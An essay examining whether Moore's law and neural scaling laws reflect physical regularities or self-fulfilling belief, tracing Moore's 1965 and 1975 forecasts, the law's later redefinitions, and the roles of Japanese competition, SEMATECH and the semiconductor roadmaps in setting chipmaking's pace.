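# Moore's law and neural scaling laws: self-fulfilling industry trends or natural regularities?

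## What makes a trend self-fulfilling

Moore's law is a forecast about computer chips (integrated circuits), which are small pieces of silicon that carry many electronic components, chiefly transistors that act as switches. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a steady pace. He revised the pace in 1975, but the doubling continued for decades, and the industry came to plan around it.

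Neural scaling laws are much younger than Moore's law. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers train it by feeding it examples and repeatedly adjusting the parameters to reduce its errors. The loss measures these errors. For a language model, it measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. A neural scaling law is a curve, fitted to experiments, that relates the loss to the training compute, the amount of data or the number of parameters.

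Moore's law and neural scaling laws both appear as long straight lines on graphs with logarithmic axes, but people disagree about whether they are laws of physics. The historian Cyrus Mody contrasts two views of the chip trend in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* Kevin Kelly, a former editor of *Wired*, holds that the pace is inherent in the materials, so people can do little to speed it up and perhaps not much to slow it down. The historian David Brock compares Moore's law to an act of Congress that the leading firms keep in force because a shared target is useful to them. Mody himself compares it to supply and demand, a regularity that depends on both physical scarcity and the behavior of large numbers of people.

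### Exponential growth and power laws

A quantity grows exponentially when it is multiplied by the same factor in each equal period. If a chip starts with 1,000 components and the number doubles every two years, it reaches 32,000 after ten years and just over a million after twenty. On an ordinary graph, this growth looks almost flat for years and then rises steeply. A logarithmic axis gives equal distances to equal ratios, so the step from 1,000 to 10,000 is as long as the step from 10,000 to 100,000. Each doubling therefore takes up the same height, and the curve becomes a straight line whose slope shows the growth rate. Real chips have grown at close to this rate. According to Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts*, the average microprocessor had 2,308 transistors in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021, which is one doubling every 2.03 years.

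In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the output by a fixed factor. Suppose that a system's error halves whenever its input grows tenfold:

| Input | Error |
|---|---|
| 10 | 8 |
| 100 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 1 |

The formula is error = 16 · x^(−0.3), where x is the input. The scaling exponent, −0.3, sets how steeply the curve falls. Since 10^(−0.3) is very nearly one half, each tenfold increase in input roughly halves the error. The curve appears as a straight line only when both axes are logarithmic. Returns diminish quickly, with the first halving in the table taking 90 extra units of input and the third taking 9,000.

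A straight line on a logarithmic graph is weak evidence about what causes it. In 1920 Charles Ponzi took money from investors in Boston on the promise of a 50 percent return in 45 days, supposedly from trading postal coupons. He never tried to make the trades and paid early investors with the deposits of later ones. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs 2011) shows that the sums invested quadrupled every month, which makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and that only people's confidence in the scheme sustained this growth.

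### Trends in time and relations between inputs and outputs

A time trend, such as "doubles every two years," predicts a quantity from the date, while an input-output relation, such as "halves with every tenfold increase in input," predicts it from the amount of input, regardless of when someone supplies that input.

The two join in a simple way. Write the output as y = f(x), where x is the amount of input and f is the input-output relation. The input changes over the years as people supply more of it, so x is itself a function of time, x(t). What an observer sees over the years is

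y(t) = f(x(t)).

If f is a power law and x(t) grows exponentially, then y(t) is exponential too. With the numbers above, if the input grows tenfold every two years, the error halves every two years. Someone who plotted error against time on a log scale would get a straight line and might call it a law. If budgets then tighten so that a tenfold increase takes four years, the error halves every four years and the line bends, although f has not changed. A better method could change f and make the error fall faster, even if spending kept growing at the same rate.

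This matters for the question of belief because people can influence x(t) without changing f. According to the International AI Safety Report, as described in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the computing power that AI developers use has grown exponentially since 2012. Evidence of how much computing companies bought and built is not evidence of how a given amount of computing affects a network's loss, or vice versa.

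### Merton's bank

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, by the sociologist Robert K. Merton (1948), is the standard source for the idea that a prediction can make itself true. Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" that prompts behavior that makes it come true. In his parable, a rumor spreads in 1932 that the Last National Bank, a sound institution, is insolvent. Depositors hurry to withdraw their savings, the queue frightens other depositors, and the bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once. By contrast, astronomers' predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not affect its orbit. Merton also noted the reverse, a "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behavior in a way that makes the prophecy fail.

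In Biggs's account, someone believes that a thing has some property and acts on that belief, and the action gives the thing that property. A belief is self-fulfilling if a different belief would have led to a different outcome, for example if the bank would have survived had its depositors believed it sound. If the outcome would have been the same anyway, the belief was merely accurate. Biggs also loosens Merton's requirement that the belief start out false, allowing beliefs that are "false or arbitrary". This suits forecasts better. In 1965 there was no fact yet about how many components a chip of 1975 would have, so Moore's forecast could hardly be false at the time, but one can ask whether a different forecast would have led to a different chip.

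Biggs also uses the phrase more strictly than most people, requiring that participants misunderstand what is going on and take their belief for a plain reading of reality. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to, but they know this, so Biggs calls it a convention and not a self-fulfilling prophecy. By that test, a chip industry that knowingly keeps to a shared target would not qualify either. The looser sense, a prediction that comes true partly because people believe it and act on it, is more useful for technology. Using it requires estimating, in each case, how much the belief contributed.

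Merton's own example, the bank run, shows why. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, used language models to search old newspapers and compiled a record of 3,984 runs on American banks between 1863 and 1934. Most of the banks survived. When a run came, 59 percent of banks in the financially weakest tenth failed, while those in the strongest tenth seldom did. The economists also identified 53 runs on national banks that newspapers attributed to misinformation or confusion, the closest historical cases to Merton's parable. Eleven percent of those banks failed, and the ones that did were weak or fraudulent. Sound banks borrowed from other banks, raised money from their owners, or suspended withdrawals until the panic passed. According to a Richmond Fed summary of other work by the same economists, fewer than 8 percent of the banks that failed before federal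 deposit insurance could plausibly have been solvent banks that a run brought down.

So belief alone can perhaps sink a bank, but it rarely has. Usually it decided when a bank already in trouble would fail.

### An engine, not a camera

The economist Milton Friedman described economic theory as an engine for analyzing the world rather than a photograph of it. In *An Engine, Not a Camera*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2006) extended the metaphor to argue that a theory can change the thing it describes.

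MacKenzie's main case is the pricing of options, contracts that give the holder the right to buy or sell an asset at a set price up to a set date. In 1973 Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and the economist Robert C. Merton published a theory of what an option should cost, and in the same year the first modern options exchange opened in Chicago. Prices there came to fit the theory. According to *Constructing a market, performing theory*, a history of the exchange, this happened because markets changed in ways that made the theory's assumptions more accurate and because traders used the theory to look for mispriced options, not because the theory had found a pattern already present in prices.

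MacKenzie uses a thought experiment to argue that a badly wrong formula would have failed even if enough important people had backed it. Suppose that Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake and published a formula that gave half or double the proper price, and that everyone had used it. Sellers or buyers would have lost money steadily while other traders made nearly riskless profits at their expense, so the formula could not have lasted. Belief in the actual theory helped to make it true, but only because traders could keep using it without such losses.

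MacKenzie adds that a model has a deeper effect once people build it into procedures and software, because it then influences the actions of people who doubt it or have never heard of it. The same would hold for a forecast that a company has written into its production schedule.

MacKenzie had already applied the idea to machines in an earlier book, *Knowing Machines*, arguing that steady patterns of technical change persist partly because technologists believe they will. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, supercomputer designers broadly agreed on the likely rise in speed, at one point a factor of ten every five years. This forecast set the target for a machine called the ETA10, whose designer told MacKenzie that it had to be ten times as fast as its predecessor. A chip expert expected about a fourfold gain from better components, so the designer got the remaining factor of 2.5 by running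 several processors at once.

The expected rate of improvement also held designers back. A faster machine would have been riskier and more expensive, and designers and their managers used the expected rate to judge how much ambition was sensible. A shared forecast can therefore slow progress to the predicted rate as well as speed it up.

MacKenzie objects to "natural trajectory", the usual phrase for such patterns, because it suggests that a technology is like a thrown stone, whose path depends only on physical forces once it leaves the hand. People have to keep pushing a technology all the way. But MacKenzie does not claim that expecting a trend is always enough to produce it. Many confident technological predictions turn out wrong, and the material world also affects which patterns take hold.

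### Three ways belief can matter

Sometimes belief alone produces the result. A piece of paper is money only because people collectively treat it as money. Ponzi's returns also depended on belief for several months, since he paid earlier investors with money from new ones who expected the same returns.

In other cases, such as the supercomputers, belief directs effort, but the effort succeeds only if the goal is physically possible. If the designers had all expected a fivefold improvement, they would probably have built slower machines, but no consensus could have produced a millionfold improvement. Biggs describes an experiment that roughly illustrates this mix of belief and reality. Researchers ran a music website that displayed how often each song had been downloaded, and partway through they secretly reversed the ranking. The least popular songs gained listeners and the most popular lost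 them, as one would expect if listeners follow the crowd. Over time, though, the very best songs climbed back up.

Sometimes belief makes no difference, as with the comet. One technology can also fall under two of these descriptions at once. In y(t) = f(x(t)), the supply of input, x(t), may depend heavily on what investors and engineers expect, while f does not depend on their expectations. A laboratory that doubts a scaling law may decline to pay for a large training run, but if it runs the same training anyway, its doubts will not raise the loss.

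The three are hard to tell apart while the trend holds, because in all of them the line is straight and the forecasters are right. Four questions help to separate them, and they apply to each case, from Moore's first forecast to today's spending on AI.

1. **What is on the horizontal axis?** If it is the calendar, there is an x(t) hidden inside the trend, and someone is supplying it. If it is an amount of input, the regularity could hold in a year when nobody spends anything.

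2. **Who must do what for the pattern to continue?** For a comet, nobody need do anything. For Moore's law the list is long: Mody points out that if the global economy broke down or the market for microprocessors evaporated, firms would lack both the capital and the incentive to carry on.

3. **Does the slope move when institutions change?** In the 1920s some American states insured bank deposits and others did not, and by an estimate that Biggs reports, insurance halved the number of banks that had to suspend withdrawals because of runs. A law of nature would not have responded. The evidence is seldom so neat, since other things usually change at the same time, and MacKenzie warns that a shift of this sort is consistent with the influence of belief without proving it.

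4. **What happens when belief fails?** Merton describes white trade unionists who shut Black workers out as strikebreakers, which left many of them little other work than breaking strikes. Where unions let them in, the strikebreaking all but disappeared. A technology whose backers lose faith may behave differently. Spending falls and the time trend flattens, but if f never depended on their faith, whoever starts spending again will find it where they left it.

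## Moore's forecasts of 1965 and 1975

In the early 1960s, integrated circuits were considered expensive. The armed forces bought most of them, because a circuit on a single chip cost far more than the same circuit wired together from separate parts. Some critics doubted that this could change. Transistor yield (the share of finished devices that work) was then 10 to 20 percent. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) recalls the critics' argument that if a circuit needs eight transistors and each has a 20 percent chance of working, only about one circuit in 390,000 (0.2⁸) will work.

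Moore directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits, and could see in the laboratory that the technology was improving quickly. When the trade magazine *Electronics* asked him for a ten-year forecast, he used it to argue that chips would become the cheapest way to make electronics. He cared much less about the exact rate of growth. "Really the precision wasn't even important," he said in *Gordon E. Moore*, a 1997 Scientific American interview.

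### The cheapest chip

*Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) based its forecast on two opposing effects of adding components to a chip. A simple chip cost about the same to make and package however many components it carried, so adding components lowered the cost of each one. But each extra component also added another chance of a defect, and a single defect could ruin the chip.

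As a made-up example, suppose every chip costs 100 cents to make and each component has a 2 percent chance of spoiling it. The last column repeats the calculation for a factory that has cut this chance to 1 percent.

| Components per chip | Chips that work (2% defects) | Cents per working component (2% defects) | Cents per working component (1% defects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 12.2 | 11.1 |
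| 25 | 60% | 6.6 | 5.1 |
| 50 | 36% | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 13% | 7.5 | 2.7 |
| 200 | 2% | 28.4 | 3.7 |

As the number of components on a chip increases, the cost per component falls to a minimum and then rises. When the factory halves its defects, the number of components that minimizes this cost grows from about 50 to about 100, and the minimum cost halves.

Moore drew curves like these for real chips. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. He expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much. To look further ahead, he plotted the number of components against the year on a logarithmic scale. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, part of its history of the chip industry, Moore's article grew out of an internal Fairchild paper in which he had drawn a line through five points from 1959 to 1964. The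 line showed the number of components doubling every year and, extended to 1975, reached 65,000.

The numbers in Moore's 1965 article are not quite consistent. Microprocessor Report (2004) started from 50 components in 1965, doubled every year, and got 1,600 for 1970 and 51,200 for 1975. Moore's figure for 1975 makes sense if the line starts with the single transistor of 1959, since sixteen doublings of one give 65,536. But that line gives 2,048 for 1970, about twice Moore's forecast.

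*The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, published by Ilkka Tuomi in 2002, traced the mismatch to two arguments that Moore had run together. The 1,000 figure came from the cost curves, while the 65,000 figure came from chips that firms had already built or were about to release, which Moore presented as the cheapest ones. On Tuomi's reading, the lowest points of the cost curves moved from about 10 components in 1962 to about 50 in 1965, doubling every 15 or 16 months. At that rate, the figure for 1975 would have been only about 11,000 components. The annual doubling therefore came from a choice of data points that the cost argument did not require.

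Moore also did not expect components to shrink. At the spacing manufacturers already used, 500 components to the inch, a square inch could hold 250,000, so 65,000 would need about a quarter of a square inch. The silicon wafers on which chips were made were an inch or more across. Moore saw no need for new research or new processes to raise yields, and wrote that "only the engineering effort is needed." The original forecast was about bigger chips with fewer defects, while later versions of the law are mostly about shrinking components, a difference that the economist Kenneth Flamm stresses in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (2004).

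### Sixteen doublings, accounted for

Ten years later Moore had left Fairchild to co-found Intel, and he went back to see what had happened. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, took the annual doubling as given and asked where it had come from. Flamm writes the accounting as an equation:

components per chip = k × (area of chip ÷ area per component)

Here k is everything that neither larger chips nor finer lines explain. Moore measured the other two terms and obtained k by division. He called it "circuit and device cleverness," which mostly meant designing circuits that wasted less silicon.

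The largest chips had grown about 20-fold in area since 1959. Lines had narrowed from about 25 micrometers in 1961 to 5 in 1975. Because components shrink in both length and width, this packed about 25 times as many into the same area. Moore's fitted trend for the whole period gave a 32-fold increase in density. Larger chips and finer lines together accounted for a factor of 640 in the 65,000-fold growth in components per chip, leaving a factor of about 100 to other causes.

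| Source of growth, 1959 to 1975 | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 |
| Finer lines and spaces | 32 | 5.0 |
| Cleverness (what was left over) | about 100 | 6.7 |
| Total | about 65,000 | 16 |

Cleverness had therefore contributed more than either of the other two factors. The table also shows that the 1965 forecast had come close, though the gains came in a different way from the one Moore had described. He had imagined a quarter-square-inch chip with components at the old spacing. In 1975 he expected the largest chips to reach only about 0.09 square inches by 1980, and they could hold so much because the lines had become finer and the layouts tighter.

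The total of 65,000 is somewhat doubtful because Moore took it from the annual doubling law itself. His newest chip was a memory of 16,384 bits, and Tuomi points out that Moore plotted it at roughly 32,000 components but then calculated as if it had about 64,000. With 32,000, the factor left over for cleverness falls from 100 to 50. Moore found this factor by division, so any error in the other numbers carries over into it, and the importance of cleverness is less certain than the table suggests.

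Moore expected a slowdown because chip designs had almost no wasted space left to remove. The new memory, a charge-coupled device (CCD), holds information as packets of electric charge and moves them from one position to the next. It needs no wiring contacts inside the array, and its parts can sit as close together as the manufacturing process allows. Moore estimated that clever design could add at most another factor of four. He saw no such limit on chip area or line width in the near future.

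Without the contribution from cleverness, the table gives 9.3 doublings over 16 years, or one every 21 months. Moore's own calculation was rougher. He recalled in 2006 that he had rounded the share of cleverness up to half, which turned a doubling every year into a doubling every two years. In the 1975 paper he expected growth to approach that slower rate "by the end of the decade."

### The memories that failed

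The delay was a mistake, which Moore later blamed on knowing too much. Intel had a 32-kilobit CCD memory nearly ready for production, with 64-kilobit and 256-kilobit versions not far behind. He thought these would sustain the annual doubling for a few more years, so he allowed five years for the pace to change.

CCD memories turned out to be very sensitive to radiation. A single alpha particle from traces of radioactive material in a chip's packaging could erase several bits. The errors were random, and nobody could reproduce them. Intel released only one CCD memory.

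The growth rate fell at once. Over five years, annual doubling multiplies the count by 32, while doubling every two years multiplies it by less than six. Moore predicted the new rate about correctly but was wrong about when it would start, and he says his forecast would have been much more accurate if he had begun the slower line in 1975.

In both forecasts, Moore was partly reporting what engineers in his own company had already done. The last point on the 1965 graph was a device of about 60 components that Fairchild was about to introduce, and the last point on the 1975 graph was an Intel memory just reaching the market. This inside knowledge made him a well-informed forecaster, but it misled him when one of those products failed.

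### A graph with a gap in it

Moore's 1975 graph has a few points in the early 1960s and a cluster in the 1970s, but no chips from 1965 to 1968. In a 1979 paper he explained that it had been hard to find any product from those years that came near the limit of what manufacturing technology allowed. He was plotting that limit, and most products fell short of it, so he left them out. If he had included them, the line would have dipped in the middle.

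Manufacturers in those years could make chips more complex than anyone had a use for. Packages had too few connecting wires for very complex chips, and design was an even worse problem, as Tuomi recounts from the 1979 paper. A complex chip tended to suit only one customer, and Moore remembered discussions about how to design and test several hundred new types of part every week, in batches of perhaps 10 to 100 each. In a 2005 conversation with Caltech professor Carver Mead, transcribed in Microprocessor Report (2005), Moore said the whole industry was then building only about 10,000 computers a year, so design cost far more than everything else. Calculators and memory chips solved the problem because makers could sell one design in huge numbers.

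So the trend depended on customers as well as engineers, and for about four years the customers were missing. The graph does not show this, because a straight line runs across those years.

Many more people saw the graph without Moore's explanation. In 1977 Robert Noyce, who had founded both Fairchild and Intel with Moore, used the same curves in articles for *Science* and *Scientific American*. Moore had labeled his as a count for "complex integrated circuits," but Noyce's label in *Science* was "circuit complexity versus time of introduction," which made a selection of the most advanced chips look like a record of chips in general. Noyce also used the name "Moore's law," which Mead had coined a little earlier, and other writers copied the graphs widely. The popular idea of an unbroken law may have begun with these two articles, which reached a general audience just as interest in chips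 was growing, but this is hard to prove.

Moore had meanwhile changed what he was counting. In 1965 he forecast the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component. By 1975 he was tracking the most complex chip that anyone could make, and Tuomi notes that he did not announce the switch. In the 1979 paper Moore called the curve a limit, and most Intel chips of 1977 and 1978 were ten to a thousand times below it.

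From the late 1970s, Moore's law can be checked against a more consistent product, dynamic random-access memory (DRAM). A DRAM chip repeats one small cell thousands or millions of times, so successive generations are easy to compare. Across 43 DRAM chips that entered volume production between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s, the number of transistors per square millimeter fits an exponential curve that doubles about every 26 months. The curve accounts for 76 percent of the variation among the chips, which is a good fit for industrial data. However, it was fitted after the fact, and Moore's 1975 paper had said only that the new rate might be close to two years, so almost any steady pace near that would have counted as a success. The curve also leaves out growth in the size of the chips.

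### Where "18 months" came from

In the best-known version of the law, the number of components doubles every 18 months. Moore always denied saying this. Tuomi quotes him as saying, "I said one year, and then two years." But in April 2002, Intel credited him on its website with predicting 18 months in the 1965 article.

Flamm traces the 18-month figure to memory chips. Each new DRAM generation held four times as much as the last and arrived about three years later, which is equivalent to doubling every 18 months. The figure also fell midway between Moore's two published rates, so it was easy to accept as a correction to both. Microprocessor Report describes its origin as "splitting the difference." The DRAM explanation is consistent with density doubling about every 26 months, because chips also grew larger, so the number of bits per chip grew faster than either density or chip size.

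Moore gave another account of the 18-month figure. He said a colleague at Intel had combined the two-year doubling of transistors with the rise in clock speed, the number of cycles a processor runs per second, to get a doubling of performance every 18 months. Tuomi doubts this because people were already quoting 18 months in the 1980s, and the clock speeds of personal computers rose slowly until about 1994.

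The 18-month figure, whatever its source, spread without much checking. Tuomi cites a 2001 comment by Brenner, who pointed out that a graph in *Physics Today* showed a doubling about every 26 months, while its caption gave the rate as a fourfold rise every three years, or a doubling every 18 months. The chip industry's 2001 planning document defined the law as a doubling every 18 months but based its own near-term microprocessor forecasts on a doubling every three years.

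### Did the law ever hold?

Tuomi concludes that Moore's law will never end because it was never valid. He fitted trends to the transistor counts of Intel microprocessors and found a doubling time of about 22 months in the first decade, about 33 months after the 80386 chip of the mid-1980s, and about 54 months across the Pentium families of the 1990s. If counts had doubled every 18 months from the first microprocessor in 1971, a chip in 2000 would have had about 1.4 billion more transistors than the Pentium 4.

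Transistor counts also depend on what designers put on the chip. In 1998 Intel replaced a Celeron processor of 7.5 million transistors with one of 19 million within a couple of months. The extra transistors were for memory that had previously sat on separate chips or that the cheaper model had lacked.

Dates are just as ambiguous. Tuomi shows that the 16-kilobit DRAM could be dated to 1976, when it came on the market, or to around 1983, based on the number sold. If component counts double every two years, a seven-year shift changes the expected count by a factor of about eleven. Moore's first forecast concerned the cheapest chip, so the later date is at least as justified as the earlier one, though hardly any graph of the law uses it.

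Versions of Moore's law about computing power for a given price are even less accurate. Studies that adjust prices for quality found that computers became 20 to 30 percent cheaper per year until around 1990, which halves the price every two to three years.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, known for forecasts of accelerating technological change, published a reply. He argued that the case for exponential growth in computing rests on how much computation a dollar buys, not on transistor counts or an exact doubling time. That amount had been growing through mechanical calculators, relays and vacuum tubes, long before anyone made a chip. A doubling time of two years instead of 18 months would change the dates of a forecast, but growth would still be exponential.

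Kurzweil has a point about the shape of the curve. Tuomi's own figures run from 2,250 transistors in 1971 to 42 million in 2000, a doubling about every 24 or 25 months, which is very close to Moore's 1975 rate. An error of only a few months in the doubling time can produce an enormous error in the predicted transistor count after thirty years. But the growth rate fell by more than half within those three decades before recovering, and Kurzweil's law is hard to test because it allows any doubling time and any measure of computing. It is also a different claim from Moore's.

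Tuomi also argues that the law did not drive the industry. He attributes the growth to unusual economic conditions. Chipmakers could sell nearly everything they could make, and the microprocessor let them pass most of the cost of design to the people who wrote software for it. When demand collapsed in the mid-1980s, progress slowed. By Tuomi's count, the speed ratings of Intel processors did not rise for about three and a half years after 1982. The 54-month doubling is perhaps better evidence for him, since it shows that Intel's transistor counts did not keep to the law's schedule in the 1990s, when the law was already famous.

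Engineers, as Moore described it, were mainly trying to keep to a schedule for new generations of manufacturing technology, not for transistor counts on microprocessors. He said that firms shortened the time between generations from three years to two because they had noticed the trend and wanted to get ahead of one another. Manufacturing can stay on schedule even when transistor counts do not, because designers may make little use of the extra room.

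### How much of the accuracy came from redefinition

Microprocessor Report tested each version of the law by projecting it from 50 components in 1965 to 2004. The last row below applies each of Moore's rates only to the years for which he proposed it, ignoring the five-year delay.

| Version, from 50 components in 1965 | Forecast for 2004 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 12 months | 27.4 trillion |
| Doubling every 18 months | 3.3 billion |
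| Doubling every 24 months | 37 million |
| Every 12 months to 1975, then every 24 | about 1.2 billion |

In 2004, Intel's Pentium 4 had 125 million transistors, and Intel's largest server chip, an Itanium 2, had 592 million. After 39 years, Moore's two forecasts combined come within about one doubling of the largest chip. They are almost ten times too high for the Pentium 4, which was much closer to the kind of chip the 1965 article was about.

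Moore's 1975 revision lowered the forecast for 2004 by a factor of about 23,000. The revision was legitimate, because he published the slower rate before most of the data came in and gave a reason for it. His 1965 forecast missed by one or two doublings out of ten, depending on how one counts the components of a 16-kilobit memory. His 1975 forecast got the slope right but was wrong about when growth would slow. Both were very good for long extrapolations from a handful of points.

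Redefinition explains why a single law seems to have held since 1965. That impression depends on a change of rate, a switch from the cheapest chip to the most complex one, a gap in the data, and a later choice of whichever product line fitted best. All the measures rise roughly exponentially over the long run, but the precise doubling time of 18 or 24 months is much less consistent across them.

### When belief could first have mattered

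In a 2005 interview Moore said of the 1975 forecast, "I don't think anybody was planning their business around it." He thought nobody had been paying attention. If so, belief in Moore's law cannot explain the annual doubling from 1959 to 1975, the fastest growth in the record.

A recollection after thirty years is weak evidence by itself, but other facts support this one. The law had no name until the mid-1970s. Firms fell well behind the curve in the late 1960s, soon after Moore published it, and nobody seems to have treated this as missing a target.

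The industry also had no shared expectation for firms to follow. Moore recalled a 1964 panel at which one executive forecast that the industry would make 750 million logic gates a year, another that a single wafer would hold 250,000 gates, and a third that a finished wafer would cost $10. Together, these forecasts implied that the industry's entire annual output would cost $30,000 to make. Moore thought 250,000 gates per wafer was ridiculous, but the industry later achieved it.

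However, Moore ran Fairchild's research and later Intel, so his expectations may have shaped the chips from which he drew his data points, even if no competitor paid attention to them. That would still be the effect of one influential manager's belief, which is very different from an industry working to a shared timetable.

Belief in Moore's law could have begun to affect the industry's pace on a larger scale in the late 1970s, after Noyce's articles, and more plausibly in the 1980s. By the mid-1980s, people in the industry identified its pace with Moore's law, and Japanese memory makers had made it dangerous to fall behind. Moore described roughly the same sequence in 2006. At the beginning, he wrote, the industry did not analyze its pace explicitly. Then people increasingly recognized a pattern "and we deliberately tried to continue it."

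## How competition and industry roadmaps set the pace of chipmaking

Chipmakers in the 1980s had reason to keep up with Moore's law because their competitors probably would. Japanese firms had greatly increased this pressure by entering the memory market in the late 1970s. In the 1990s American firms also began publishing a roadmap of the technical targets the industry expected to need and when. Soon afterward, new generations of manufacturing technology began to arrive every two years instead of every three. This speedup is the best available test of whether people can change the pace of Moore's law by organizing around it, though several other things changed in the same years.

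### The race to make the 64K memory chip

Until the late 1970s, chipmakers produced many kinds of chip by many methods, with at least eleven competing families of circuit design. By about 1979 they had settled on one family for almost all important products, and their manufacturing methods had stabilized, so newcomers could enter more easily. DRAM, the standard computer memory chip, was the most attractive product for a newcomer. One firm's DRAM could replace another's, so buyers chose mainly on price, and they wanted almost as many chips as the industry could make.

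In 1974 the president of Japan's national telephone company judged that the country was about three years behind the United States in advanced chips. From 1976 to 1979 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry ran a research program with Fujitsu, Hitachi, Toshiba, NEC and Mitsubishi on very-large-scale integration (VLSI), meaning chips with more than about 100,000 components. The government contributed roughly a quarter of a billion dollars, or 40 percent of the cost. The program's greatest effect was on production methods.

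American firms had been much better at inventing new devices than at making them, and by the end of the 1980s Japanese factories had pulled far ahead. Gordon Moore later described the gap in a talk that appears in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience*. American factories finished 80 to 90 percent of the wafers they started, while Japanese factories finished 98 percent. Japanese plants also processed wafers two to three times as fast with the same equipment.

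In 1976, three American companies launched the 16K DRAM, a memory chip that holds about 16,000 bits. Two Japanese firms followed in 1977 with American-designed chips. For the 64K generation, American firms adopted untried techniques early to get a head start on the 256K chip, and almost every project ran into unexpected problems. Japanese firms improved their 16K designs instead and reached the market almost two years ahead. Only Motorola and Texas Instruments kept up, by redesigning their chips quickly and at enormous cost. By 1983, Japanese companies had three-quarters of the world DRAM market.

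The cost of making a memory chip falls steeply as output grows, so firms that lagged lost money. The first companies to sell a new generation could increase production and cut prices, and latecomers had to match those prices while their own costs were still high. Trying to skip ahead was also risky because it required techniques that might not work in time, as the American companies discovered. The safest plan was to release each generation on schedule with modest improvements.

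Competition between countries also made it less likely that one technical problem would hold up the whole industry. When a few American firms supplied most of the market, a problem that delayed several of them could delay a whole generation of chips, because nobody else could make enough. Firms in different countries used different methods and seldom got stuck on the same problem at the same time, so a firm that was late risked losing customers to the others.

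This explains why firms kept to a schedule, but not why a new generation came every three years. Flamm connects the interval to lithography, the process of printing circuit patterns on silicon with light. New lithography equipment usually arrived about every three years and shrank the smallest features by about 30 percent in each direction, which roughly halved the area per component. Memory makers were usually the first to use the new equipment, so DRAM generations followed the same rhythm. In Flamm's account, firms planned around this timetable because they expected their competitors to do the same, even though a slower pace might have been more profitable if everyone had adopted it.

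### Why toolmakers need a date

Early chip companies built much of their own equipment. Moore remembered a Fairchild technician who spent nights and weekends at home making the fine tubes used to bond gold wires. This side business grew so large that the technician left to found one of the first chip equipment companies, according to Schaller's *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"* (1996). By about 2000, chip equipment was a roughly $50 billion business. Chipmakers relied on their suppliers for new ways to print finer lines, as William Spencer, who ran the industry's research consortium in the 1990s, explained in the National Research Council's *Semiconductors* (2002).

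Making a chip takes many steps, such as printing, etching, depositing metal and polishing, and different companies make the machines for each one. A machine that prints finer lines is of little use until someone sells a light-sensitive coating that can record them and an etching machine that can cut them. Each supplier has to start work years in advance, and its product will not sell unless the others finish at about the same time.

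Setting the wrong date for a transition can be expensive. In the 1990s the industry planned to move from silicon wafers 200 millimeters across to 300-millimeter wafers, which hold more than twice as many chips. Moore said that firms had to make this change in "lock step," because toolmakers could not afford to develop new generations of equipment for both sizes. Suppliers invested in 300-millimeter machines before chipmakers were willing to accept them, and some complained that the consortium had started too early.

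In IEEE Spectrum, Cyrus Mody gives another reason the industry needed a shared target. Moore's companies, Fairchild and Intel, kept their researchers close to the factory and left long-range research to larger firms such as IBM and RCA. Other chipmakers copied this successful model, and long-range research moved to equipment makers, universities, consortia and governments. These organizations depended on one another but could not see everything the others were doing, so they needed a common target.

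### From a consortium to a roadmap

In 1987 the Defense Science Board, which advises the American military, warned that the decline of the country's chipmakers threatened national security. This led to SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chip companies. The companies paid about $100 million a year, and the federal government matched it. A 1984 law gave registered research consortia a partial exemption from antitrust rules. Before this, Moore said, firms could hardly discuss their technical plans except at certain conferences. Once they could talk, they found they were all working on much the same problems.

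SEMATECH started slowly. Some members expected to receive the next generation of technology, while others expected joint research on manufacturing. The consortium spent heavily on production lines but learned little from them, because it was hard to improve manufacturing without running a factory at full volume. It then turned to American toolmakers, many of them small firms with a single product. It helped them build more reliable machines and understand what chipmakers would need.

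Spencer and Seidel (2004), in *International Technology Roadmaps*, describe how this work grew into a schedule for the whole industry. SEMATECH began holding planning workshops in 1987. In April 1991 a federal advisory committee held another, called MicroTech 2000, to plan a jump of about one generation so that American firms could produce a one-gigabit memory chip by 2000. The general view was that the technology could move faster, but people in the industry doubted the extra speed was worth the cost. Spencer later recalled that the industry disliked the idea of skipping a generation.

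The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, took over the planning and made Moore chairman of its technology committee. In November 1992 about 200 people from companies, universities and government met for three days in Texas. Eleven working groups, covering subjects such as lithography, wiring and packaging, produced a 15-year roadmap. Almost 300 people worked on a second edition in 1994.

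The 1994 planners assumed that chip complexity would keep quadrupling every three years until 2010. Many experts thought this pace too hard to sustain, but the participants could not agree on a slower one, so they kept the existing rate, Moore's law, partly because everyone already knew it.

### How a doubling time became a list of targets

Nobody can design a machine from a doubling time alone, so the planners had to work out what the doubling would require of each part of the process. The table below shows the main targets for memory chips from the 1992 roadmap, as reproduced by Spencer and Seidel. Feature sizes are in micrometers (thousandths of a millimeter).

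| Start of production | Smallest feature | Memory per chip | Chip area | Processing cost per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 0.5 | 16 megabits | 132 mm² | $4.00 |
| 1995 | 0.35 | 64 megabits | 200 mm² | $3.90 |
| 1998 | 0.25 | 256 megabits | 320 mm² | $3.80 |
| 2001 | 0.18 | 1 gigabit | 500 mm² | $3.70 |
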